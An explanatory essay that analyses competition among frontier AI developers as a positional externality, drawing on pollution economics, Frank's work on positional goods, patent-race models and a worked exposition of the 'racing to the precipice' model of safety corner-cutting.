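# Racing between AI developers as a positional externality

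## The race between AI developers and the idea of an externality

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and each wants to lead. They are racing when they develop faster, or do less safety work, than they would if they could all decide together. When one company speeds up, the others fall behind and have a reason to cut safety work to keep up. Economists call this kind of harm a positional externality because it comes from lowering others' rank relative to the actor. The term builds on the idea of an ordinary externality, of which pollution is the textbook example, and much of the argument over how to slow AI development depends on how closely a race resembles pollution.

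### The frontier developers

Such companies are usually called frontier developers. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) counted four big ones: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Longer lists add Meta, which owns Facebook. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, Meta signed the White House's 2026 accord on AI safety, as did the chip maker Nvidia and the four developers or their parent companies.

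California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it sets extra duties for "large" frontier developers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The statute does not cover a startup that builds products on another company's model.

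The companies just behind the leaders also determine how much a lead is worth. The Institute of Foundation Models is an open-source developer backed by the United Arab Emirates. David Bellamy, who works there, estimated in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A delay of several weeks for safety testing would use up a sizeable part of a six-month lead.

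### What leading brings, and what safety work costs

Leading the race brings a developer customers, but how many is disputed. Bellamy expects that if everyone froze development, the company with the strongest model at that point would dominate the market. But Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the newest models. The same article cites an index by the payments company Ramp, in which the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of what model companies earn from business customers. Bellamy and Mikhailov could both be right if those heavy spenders are also the ones who insist on the best model, which is plausible but unproven.

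Investors care about rank too. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that has just slipped to third has a weaker case to make to buyers. Rank probably matters to staff as well, since researchers who want to study the strongest models have to work somewhere that has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, relies on a similar argument that careful developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research.

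A lasting lead would be the largest prize, if one is possible. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, the company with the best model also has the best tool for making its successor, and a lead of months that would once have closed could grow instead. The strength of this effect is unclear. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), said that AI systems were speeding up parts of the research but that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening. A permanent lead is therefore a conjecture, but a company can fear that a rival will gain one without being sure that it is possible.

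Safety work, by contrast, takes time and resources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs", in a post quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. Writing one takes staff time and delays the model. Anthropic lost time in 2026 when it paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward, for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale beyond 2026, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

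Safety work also uses compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run models. Lehane described two safeguards that OpenAI added for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra: monitoring of everything the model does in a task, including its written reasoning, and a compulsory test of its behaviour before wider use inside the company. The monitoring uses compute every time the model runs. Compute is already scarce. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that a developer has to balance serving its users against training while memory chips are short. Safety work competes with both for the same compute. Lehane did not say what share it uses, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much a developer would save by skipping it.

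### Externalities and three ways to correct them

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. Suppose a dye works empties its waste into a river upstream of a fishery, and one more batch of cloth would earn the works $100 but kill fish worth $150. The owner counts only the $100 and makes the batch. The two businesses together end up $50 poorer, even though the owner made no mistake, since the batch was profitable for the dye works.

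The first standard remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the English economist Arthur Pigou. It equals the harm an action does to others, here $150 a batch. The works then drops the batch that would have earned $100 and still makes any batch that earns $200, which is the right result because that cloth is worth more than the fish. The government can set the tax without knowing how much each batch earns, but it has to know what the fish are worth, since a tax based on a bad estimate of the harm will stop too much cloth or too little.

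Under an emissions cap, the government decides how much waste the river can take and forbids any more. It no longer needs to put a price on each fish, but it has to set the limit well and measure the discharge. Where several dye works share the river, the government can issue permits and let the owners trade them, so that the works with the most valuable cloth ends up doing most of the dyeing.

The third remedy needs courts but no regulator. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the two parties can strike a bargain. If the law lets the works pollute, the fishery can offer it $120 to skip the batch. The works then gains $20 more than it would from making the cloth, and the fishery loses $120 instead of $150. If the law gives the fishery a right to clean water, the works would have to pay at least $150 for permission, which is more than the $100 it would gain from the batch. Either way, the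 works does not make the batch, and the law determines only whether the fishery has to pay. The argument depends on clear rights, easy negotiation and promises that a court will enforce. With forty works and a thousand fishing families, bargaining usually fails because everyone would prefer that someone else pay.

### Nash equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

AI developers watch each other, whereas the dye works can ruin the fishery without considering what the fishery does. Economists analyze this kind of interaction with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If everybody drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, so driving on the right is an equilibrium. Driving on the left is also an equilibrium, so a game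 can have more than one. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies this concept to a race between two AI firms in which each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain, at any point in the race, by departing from its own strategy.

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with a bad equilibrium. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for confessing. Confessing shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Two AI developers choosing between thorough testing and a quick release can face the same problem. For each developer, a quick release takes the lead if the rival tests and avoids falling behind if the rival also releases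 quickly. Both therefore hurry, and they finish in the order they started in, with less testing done. Neither has misjudged anything, so explaining the situation to them doesn't change their choices, and a promise to test helps only if someone can enforce it.

### Would they slow down if their rivals did?

Developers have described their position in roughly these terms. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis and Amodei whether they would welcome a slower pace, and both said yes, according to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*. Both gave other people as the reason they had not slowed down. Amodei pointed to geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace, and Hassabis said that a slowdown "would require some coordination", according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of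 Global A.I. Integration* (2026).

Anthropic has written the condition into policy. The April 2026 version of its framework states that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic promises to delay in two cases. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes the lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it does not promise to.

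In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down together. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, while critics, from the smaller developer Cohere to the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, saw it as a bid for protection from competition, The Indian Express reported. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected a coordinated slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had already asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

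"We would slow down if they did" is weak evidence of a developer's intentions, because a developer that planned to race regardless would lose nothing by saying it. TechRadar noted that none of the companies backing Amodei had named a forthcoming model that it would delay. The statement is also ambiguous in a way that matters for policy. In a true prisoner's dilemma it is literally false, since a developer whose rivals slowed down would do best by pressing on and taking the lead. It can then mean only that the developer would accept a rule binding everyone, itself included. But if running ahead is dangerous enough that each developer would prefer to slow down once the others had, then slowing together is also an equilibrium. In that case, racing persists only because developers don't trust each other to hold back, and good information about rivals could replace much of the enforcement. Fudenberg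 and Koh find both situations in their model, depending on how likely a disaster is.

Racing between AI developers is in part very similar to pollution. A developer that runs ahead of safety research raises the chance of a disaster that would hit everyone, but it counts only its own share of the loss, much as a dye works ignores the harm its waste does to fish in a river. A tax, a cap or a bargain might in principle correct this, though a bargain between developers seems odd. The dye works would bargain with the people it harms, but developers who agree to slow down are all polluters, and the public that bears the danger takes no part in the agreement.

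The comparison with pollution is weaker when it comes to rank. The dye works gains nothing from killing fish, and its owner would be just as happy if the fishery moved to another river. But part of a developer's gain from speed is its rivals' loss, as when customers switch or investors reconsider. Unlike the fishery, the rivals can respond in kind, speeding up until the original ranking is restored and everyone is moving faster than before.

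## How harm through relative position works

### Hockey helmets and positional goods

Ice hockey offers a simple case of rivals responding in kind. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with a *Newsweek* story about professional players who went without helmets. One player called this foolish but said he did it "because the other guys don't" wear them, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. Don Awrey of the Boston Bruins announced that he would start wearing a helmet after he saw Teddy Green's head injury, but Schelling noted that Awrey hadn't done so.

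Some of the players' reasons, such as vanity and fear of ridicule, had little to do with winning. But many players also believed that a helmet would make them less effective, and economists have used this reason most. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), a player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which raises his team's chances, but he accepts a greater risk of injury in return. Once his opponents take off their helmets too, the teams are as evenly matched as before and everyone is in more danger. The column says that players who vote in a secret ballot almost always want a rule that requires helmets.

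In 1976 Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" for things that economic growth cannot supply to everybody. The economist Robert Frank illustrated the idea in *Consumption Externalities and the Financing of Social Services* (1996) with houses that have a fine view. If a tenth of the homes in an area have a view, the richest tenth of families will live in them, however much everyone earns.

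Frank's own definition depends on comparison more than on fixed supply. He set out the term "positional externality" in a 1991 chapter for a book in Schelling's honour. *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (Frank 2008) defines a positional good as one whose value depends strongly on how it compares with others of its kind. A positional externality occurs when new purchases change that comparison. If some job candidates wear expensive tailored suits to interviews, the others make a worse impression in their existing suits. They may then buy better ones, and everyone has spent more for the same chance of getting the job.

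### Giving up safety to get ahead

Frank has applied this reasoning to workplace safety several times. In *Should regulators care that we buy so many things*, Frank (2024) starts from the fact that parents want good schools for their children. A good school is one that is better than most others nearby, and such schools tend to be in expensive neighbourhoods. Dangerous jobs pay more than safe ones, so a parent can bid for a house near a better school by taking a more dangerous job. When other parents do the same, they push up the price of those houses. Half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half, and the parents who bid now do more dangerous work.

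An invented example shows why two workers might both take a dangerous job even though both end up worse off. Suppose the dangerous job pays $1,000 a week and a safe one pays $900, and each worker values the safety at $120 a week. If neither cared about rank, both would take the safe job, giving up $100 for something worth $120. But suppose whoever earns more gets the better school, which is worth $60 a week to the winner, and falling behind costs the loser $60. A worker who switches to the dangerous job now loses $120 of safety but gains $160, $100 in pay and $60 from the school. The other worker then benefits from switching too, because he also loses $120 of safety but gains $100 in pay and recovers the $60 he lost by falling behind. Once both have switched, they are level again, and each is $20 a week worse off than when both were safe.

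If the workers also spend their extra pay bidding against each other for the same houses, they lose that pay too. The sellers gain the money, but nobody gains the safety the workers lost.

These workers' choices understate how much they value safety. Both turned it down at a price of $100, which suggests they value it at less than that, but each would pay up to $120 if the other had to pay too. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2001), Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that governments also undervalue safety by relying on such choices. US agencies used a figure of about $4 million for the value of a statistical life when deciding which safety rules were worth their cost. They based such figures largely on the extra pay that workers accept for risk. Frank and Sunstein argued for $4.7 million to $7 million, or 18% to 75% more, because a worker who buys safety alone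 falls behind his neighbours, which doesn't happen when a rule makes everyone buy it.

Frank thinks rank explains safety rules better than the two usual justifications, which are that powerful employers refuse to provide protection and that workers don't understand the danger. Employers can gain by providing protection that workers value at more than it costs. If a guard rail costs $30 a week to maintain and is worth $50 a week to the worker who uses the machine, the employer could install it and cut his weekly pay by $40, leaving each $10 better off. And coal miners knew the danger of their work, having watched relatives die of black lung disease for generations. The guard-rail argument is less convincing where workers can't judge whether a device works or don't trust the employer who offers it, so rank is probably one of several reasons for safety rules.

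### When a contest for rank is wasteful

Frank argued in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) that caring about rank causes waste only if rank matters more for some things than for others. He asked readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people, he reported, pick the smaller house. He then asked them to choose between four weeks of holiday where others get six and two weeks where others get one. Most people take the four weeks and don't mind that others have more. People with these preferences will work too much and spend too much on houses, because giving up time off for extra work lets them afford a house that ranks higher.

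Frank compared this with an arms race. A country that falls behind its rival in weapons may lose its independence, but one that falls behind in consumer goods suffers much less, so both countries move money from consumption into arms. If falling behind in consumption hurt just as much, neither would gain by moving the money. The same holds for the two workers. Suppose being safer than the other were also worth $60, and being less safe cost $60. A worker who switched to the dangerous job would gain $60 on schools and lose $60 on safety. These would cancel out, leaving him to give up $120 of safety for $100 of pay, so he would keep the safer job.

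Safety is easy to sacrifice in a contest for relative position because people's desire for it depends little on how safe others are. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply to*, part of an exchange with the economist David Friedman, Frank wrote that the demand for health and safety is among the least positional of all demands. An AI developer would be under similar pressure to sacrifice safety if its customers and investors cared more about who had the best model than about who had the best testing.

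The evidence that people care about rank is stronger than the evidence that they care about it more for some goods than for others. Frank cited a study in which a woman whose sister's husband earned more than her own husband was 16% to 25% more likely than others to look for paid work. He also cited research linking lower happiness to richer neighbours. Both findings suggest that relative income matters, but neither compares it with relative safety or leisure. For that comparison, Frank relied mainly on hypothetical choices about houses and holidays, and he did not report how many people chose each option.

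### Why the remedies are collective

A person can correct his own mistake alone. If he learns that it is irrational to finish a bad meal because he has paid for it, he can stop eating. But a job candidate who realizes that everyone spends too much on suits can't spend less without hurting his chances. Frank concludes that contests for rank need a rule that applies to everybody. *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a blog outline of his 2008 paper, uses as its model an arms control agreement, which can leave each country richer and as strong relative to the others as before.

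Schelling had worked out how many people such a rule must cover. In a prisoner's dilemma with many players, he used k for the size of the smallest group whose members would benefit from holding back together even if nobody else did. If k is the whole population, only a universal agreement is worth joining. If k is smaller, a group can go ahead without the rest, though those who stay out do even better than those who join. In whaling, if enough ships outside an agreement hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers will gain from their restraint. Schelling noted that an agreement needs enforcement unless people would keep to it once they expected others to.

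Safety rules and limits on working hours are collective remedies of this kind. But for consumer spending, Frank prefers a tax, partly because detailed regulation can be costly and intrusive. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank, 2004) compared such a tax to a charge on pollution. Frank then favored higher income tax rates on top earners, but later argued for replacing the income tax with a progressive tax on consumption. Each household would report its income and savings and pay tax on the difference, minus a standard deduction of perhaps $10,000 a person. A single person who earned $100,000 and saved $20,000 would pay tax on $70,000, at rates that rise with spending. Frank expects people to build smaller houses and hold cheaper weddings, and to miss little because everyone else would be cutting back too.

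A collective rule may not help everyone. In *Cardinal Sins?*, Hopkins (2021) modelled people who care how their visible spending compares with others'. He defined a person's status as −αD − βA, where D is how far the person is behind those who spend more and A is how far ahead of those who spend less. If people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead (α above zero and β below it), the best plan for society leaves everybody better off than an unregulated contest does. If they dislike being ahead, the plan leaves the rich worse off. Hopkins compared the rich in this case to a factory whose pollution harms only people downstream. People at the top who lose nothing in the contest are therefore the hardest to persuade to support a common rule.

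### Is it only envy?

The economist Donald Boudreaux accepts that people care about their standing but thinks governments should ignore that concern, much as they should refuse to act on prejudice against foreigners. Frank replied that many important rewards depend on rank, whatever anyone feels about it. Parents who don't care about their neighbours' houses still have to match the neighbours' spending on housing to get a child into an average school. Someone who drives a small car is in more danger when others buy heavy ones. Frank added that greed is a base emotion, as envy is, and nobody thinks this is a reason to tolerate bank robbery.

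In his 2004 lecture, Frank treated hurt feelings more cautiously. He accepted John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, but noted that free societies permit many harmful acts, such as insults, because banning them would do more damage. Following Coase, he asked who could adjust to the harm most easily. People may learn to live with a house that looks small beside the neighbours', so it might be best to leave that adjustment to them, but they can't adjust so easily to a worse school. This is a good answer to Boudreaux for schools and jobs, but it gives less support to a tax on weddings, where much of the harm comes from guests comparing one wedding with another.

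### Objections from Frank's critics

In *Assume the Positional*, a comment in *Econ Journal Watch*, Kashdan and Klein (2006) accepted that positional goods are scarce but argued that various mechanisms already reduce the waste. They accused Frank of assuming that people cannot work out solutions voluntarily. Baseball is an example in their favor, since leagues require batters to wear helmets and no government had to intervene. But a league can enforce that rule because it controls who plays, and parents who bid for houses don't belong to a body with that kind of control.

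Frank has described one way markets put a price on rank. Within a firm, pay varies less than the value of what each worker produces. Frank infers that the most productive workers give up some pay for high rank, while the least productive get extra pay for accepting low rank. This works because people can choose which firm to join. A company that loses customers to a rival gets no such compensation.

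Contests for rank can also have useful by-products. Dwight Lee, an economist at the University of Georgia, objected that Frank's analysis ignores creative destruction, the process by which new products and firms replace old ones. Buyers who want to outdo their neighbours may pay for improvements that later reach everyone. One of Frank's own examples gives this some support. He noted in 2004 that a new Honda Civic was faster and more reliable than a 1985 Honda Accord that had cost about the same after inflation. His point, however, was that the Civic's driver now shared the road with much heavier vehicles, and that being hit by one of the largest made death roughly five times as likely. Because the same competition had improved cars while making roads more dangerous, the total spent on cars doesn't measure how much was wasted.

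Frank's condition for waste requires leisure and government activities to be much less positional than the things he wants to tax, and Kashdan and Klein doubted that they are. They also thought he had overlooked the standard arguments against expanding government, and that the burden of proof should fall on people who propose coercion. *Against Makeup?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a problem of consistency: Frank's reasoning appears to favour taxing sport, where effort seems especially positional, and cutting subsidies for education, which seems at least as positional as income.

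Frank responded in the same journal with *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously* (2006), which addressed his critics' complaint that he lacked "libertarian sensibilities". He had already conceded in 2004 that early environmental regulation gave people good reason to fear government action that does more harm than good. He answered by proposing taxes, which leave people free to choose. That deals with the fear of meddling, but it doesn't show that legislators would set the rates well or spend the money on anything less positional.

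Even Schelling thought Frank might be exaggerating the waste in American consumer spending. "I think he overdoes it," he told Steelman (2005) in *Thomas Schelling*, but he forgave any exaggeration because he thought the point was important enough.

### Business stealing in patent races

Companies compete for rank in patent races, where the first to make an invention gets the patent and the second gets nothing. Suppose two firms will finish the same drug a day apart, and the patent is worth $100 million. The slower firm would willingly spend $30 million to finish two days sooner and get the patent. Patients would get the drug one day earlier, and the rival would lose $100 million, an effect economists call business stealing.

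Glenn Loury analyzed such races in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In his model, each firm pays for research at the start, and a firm that pays more is more likely to make the discovery in any given year. Let V be the value of the prize, h the firm's own rate of discovery, a the combined rate of its rivals, and r the interest rate. Before research costs, the firm's expected gain is Vh/(r + a + h). A small increase in h raises this gain by V(r + a)/(r + a + h)² per unit of h. If the invention is also worth V to society, whichever firm wins, the same increase benefits society by only Vr/(r + a + h)² per unit. The firm's incentive to hurry is therefore too strong by a factor of (r + a)/r. With an interest rate of 5% and a combined rival rate of 20% a year, it is five times too strong.

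Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each firm in such a race spends more on research than would be best for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that competing firms can together spend too much because they duplicate each other's work, even when each firm's programme is too small.

These results depend on what the invention is worth to everyone else. Customers and imitators often gain more from an invention than the inventor does, and a firm that ignores their gains may do too little research. A patent race can therefore be too slow as well as too fast, whereas a contest over interview suits has no such benefit to offset the spending. Firms in Loury's model can also go faster only by spending more. They can't skip safety work to save time, which is the central choice in the "racing to the precipice" model of AI development.

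## The "racing to the precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by skipping safety work. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University issued the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. The model is small enough to solve by hand, and several later models extend it.

### Capability, safety and enmity

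In the model, n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

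The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, the worst possible team could draw level with the best by taking no precautions while the best took them all. At µ = 10, dropping every precaution would close only a tenth of the gap between them.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the example of a firm with e = 0.4, which regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

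Enmity in this model can be high without any dislike between competitors. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extended the model to states racing for military technology. They noted that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals or because the technology would give its owner a large advantage. A developer that expects to lose its business if it comes second has high enmity, even if its staff are friendly with the winner's.

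Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. In the model, greater fear of disaster means lower enmity. Suppose a company values its own safe win at $100 billion, a rival's safe win at $60 billion and a disaster at zero. Losing to a safe rival costs it $40 billion, out of a $100 billion gap between its best and worst outcomes, so e is 0.4. If the company instead values a disaster at minus $100 billion, the gap grows to $200 billion and e falls to 0.2.

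### When nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model under three assumptions about what the teams know. In the simplest, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams face the same problem, they choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival raises its expected payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of se. The higher chance of winning therefore adds ε × se/µ to the team's expected payoff.

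The cost comes in the races that the team would have won anyway. These are 1/n of the total, and in each of them a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the cut costs ε/n. The team will keep cutting as long as se/µ is greater than 1/n. But each cut makes the prize less valuable, because the winner is more likely to ruin it. The cutting stops where the gain equals the loss:

s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

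With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Neither team gains on the other, because both cut safety by the same amount and the more capable team still wins. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half the 0.5 it would get if both chose complete safety.

The two teams can't both stay at complete safety because either would gain by cutting it. A team that cut its safety to about 0.82 while its rival took every precaution would win two races in three. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.50 to 0.54, and the rival's would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. The rival's loss is the positional externality, and it comes entirely from its lower chance of winning, as it does for the hockey player whose opponent takes off his helmet.

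### When each team knows its own capability

With private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its safety in equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is x/2, so a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety of only 0.1. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom pays for its lack of precautions, while every cut improves its chances. Human players behaved similarly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where those who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

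Strong teams don't make up for this by becoming more careful. At µ = 1, the best possible team has x = 1 and chooses a safety of 0.5, the same as it would have chosen with no information, and every other team chooses less. The overall risk rises from 50% to 67%.

Strong teams limit their precautions because the scores in the race are closer together than the capabilities. These teams give up part of their advantage to take precautions, which narrows the gaps between scores. In this example, capabilities run from 0 to 1 but scores run only from 0 to 0.5, so a team that cuts safety slightly overtakes twice as many potential rivals as it would if every team took the same precautions.

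### When everyone knows everything

With public information, all teams know each other's capabilities. The leader wins, with a safety level of Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two teams.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could catch up by lowering its own safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. Its expected payoff is the same if it lets the leader win, since half of 0.6 is also 0.3. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by overtaking it.

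Close races are therefore very dangerous. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 has a safety of 0.1 and a 90% chance of causing a disaster. With two teams and µ = 1, the average gap is one third, so the average risk is 67%.

### What raises and lowers the risk

To get the overall risk with private information, Armstrong and colleagues averaged over the winner's possible capabilities. The result is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ is below en − e + 1. With public information they averaged over the possible gaps and got 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is no more than e. When µ is larger, some leads are more than big enough for complete safety, and the formula has an additional term, (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n). At µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

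| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Halving enmity eliminates the risk for two ignorant teams, but removes only about a sixth of it when the teams have private information. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Bova and colleagues showed that sharing the winner's gains would have a similar effect.

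In every case in the table, the race is more dangerous with more teams. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms racing to artificial general intelligence divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and a larger share goes to speed when the pool is split among more firms. The 2013 paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, though a merger in its model only removes a competitor and doesn't make the merged team more capable.

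Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five is unlikely to be weak. The two risks are equal at a µ of about 3.8, and below that five teams are more dangerous than two.

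### Can information be dangerous?

The effect of information surprised the authors most. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are never in more danger than teams that know something. Whether knowing only one's own capability (private information) is more dangerous than knowing everyone's (public information) depends on enmity (e) and µ. The two are equally risky at e = 1 and µ = 1, and public information is safer at e = 0.5 and µ = 1. But with two teams, e = 1 and µ = 5, the risk is zero with no information, 5% with private information and 19% with public information. In that case, private information can lead to disaster only if every team is weak, while public information makes the race dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which is more common.

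This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a two-team race, with a parameter m for how decisive a lead is. At m = 6, a team that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the 2013 one. For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when m was below that. Luck makes a small cut in safety less likely to settle a close race, so close rivals have less reason to make one. Teams that can see they are far apart still compete less.

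Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to hurry its delayed satellite programme, which launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and American officials built missiles quickly because they believed they were behind. By the time they learned of their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases make the two effects plausible, but they are weak tests of the model. Neither shows how much safety the United States gave up, and the country might have built many missiles even with accurate figures.

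The 2013 result is a poor reason for AI developers to hide their progress. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can obstruct the trust that agreements need. Fudenberg and Koh found that when firms can respond to each other over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

### Racing without enmity

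In the 2013 model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, so no team can gain a relative advantage by causing one. Teams cut safety because they would rather win than lose, and e measures how strong that preference is. If e were zero, they would all want the safest possible outcome.

The danger of a disaster still restrains teams in the 2013 model, because a team that cuts safety makes disaster more likely whenever it wins. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision to wait or deploy, so even an enormous loss doesn't deter anyone. In *To regulate or not* (2019), an unsafe player can take the lead from its rivals, but disaster strikes only the player who behaved unsafely.

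With no information or public information, the risk falls towards zero as enmity (e) does. For two teams at µ = 1, the risk with no information is already zero at e = 0.5. With public information it is about 10% at e = 0.1 and keeps shrinking. But with private information it is still 39% at e = 0.1 and 34% at e = 0.01, and at e = 0 the formula gives one third.

The figure for e = 0 is wrong, because the formula doesn't apply there. Armstrong and colleagues derived it by assuming that capability minus safety rises with capability, so that the most capable team wins. At e = 0, the formula sets each team's safety equal to its capability. That difference is then zero for every team and they all tie, which contradicts the assumption. Teams with no enmity can all choose complete safety. None would gain by changing its choice, and there would be no risk.

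The assumption holds for any enmity above zero, and Emery-Xu and colleagues proved the equivalent for their two-team race. The 34% risk at e = 0.01 is therefore a real feature of the model. It arises because a team that takes more care may lose to one that takes less. At e = 0.01 all the scores lie within about 0.01 of each other, so a team that raised its safety by one percentage point would fall behind every possible rival, including weaker ones that take fewer precautions. Even nearly friendly teams can be stuck in a dangerous race if the first to slow down would lose to a less careful rival.

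It is doubtful that this matters much outside the model, because it requires a contest decided by minute differences in score. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, teams chose complete safety as enmity approached zero. Even without luck, the remaining risk shrinks as capability becomes more important. For two teams with almost no enmity, it falls from about 33% at µ = 1 to 4% at µ = 3.

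### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

According to the abstract of the 2016 version of *Racing to the precipice*, the model's practical lessons depend on its results persisting in more realistic models. Nobody has measured µ or e for real developers, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The directions of the effects are more useful, but they depend on several simplifications.

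Each team in the model chooses its safety level once. It can't start carefully, watch its rivals and respond, so no promise or threat about the future can restrain anyone. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, with each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. But teams that can respond to each other's cuts can also respond to restraint, which later dynamic models explore. Real developers can also change course after a scare, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it paused its riskier training environments, but teams in the 2013 model can't.

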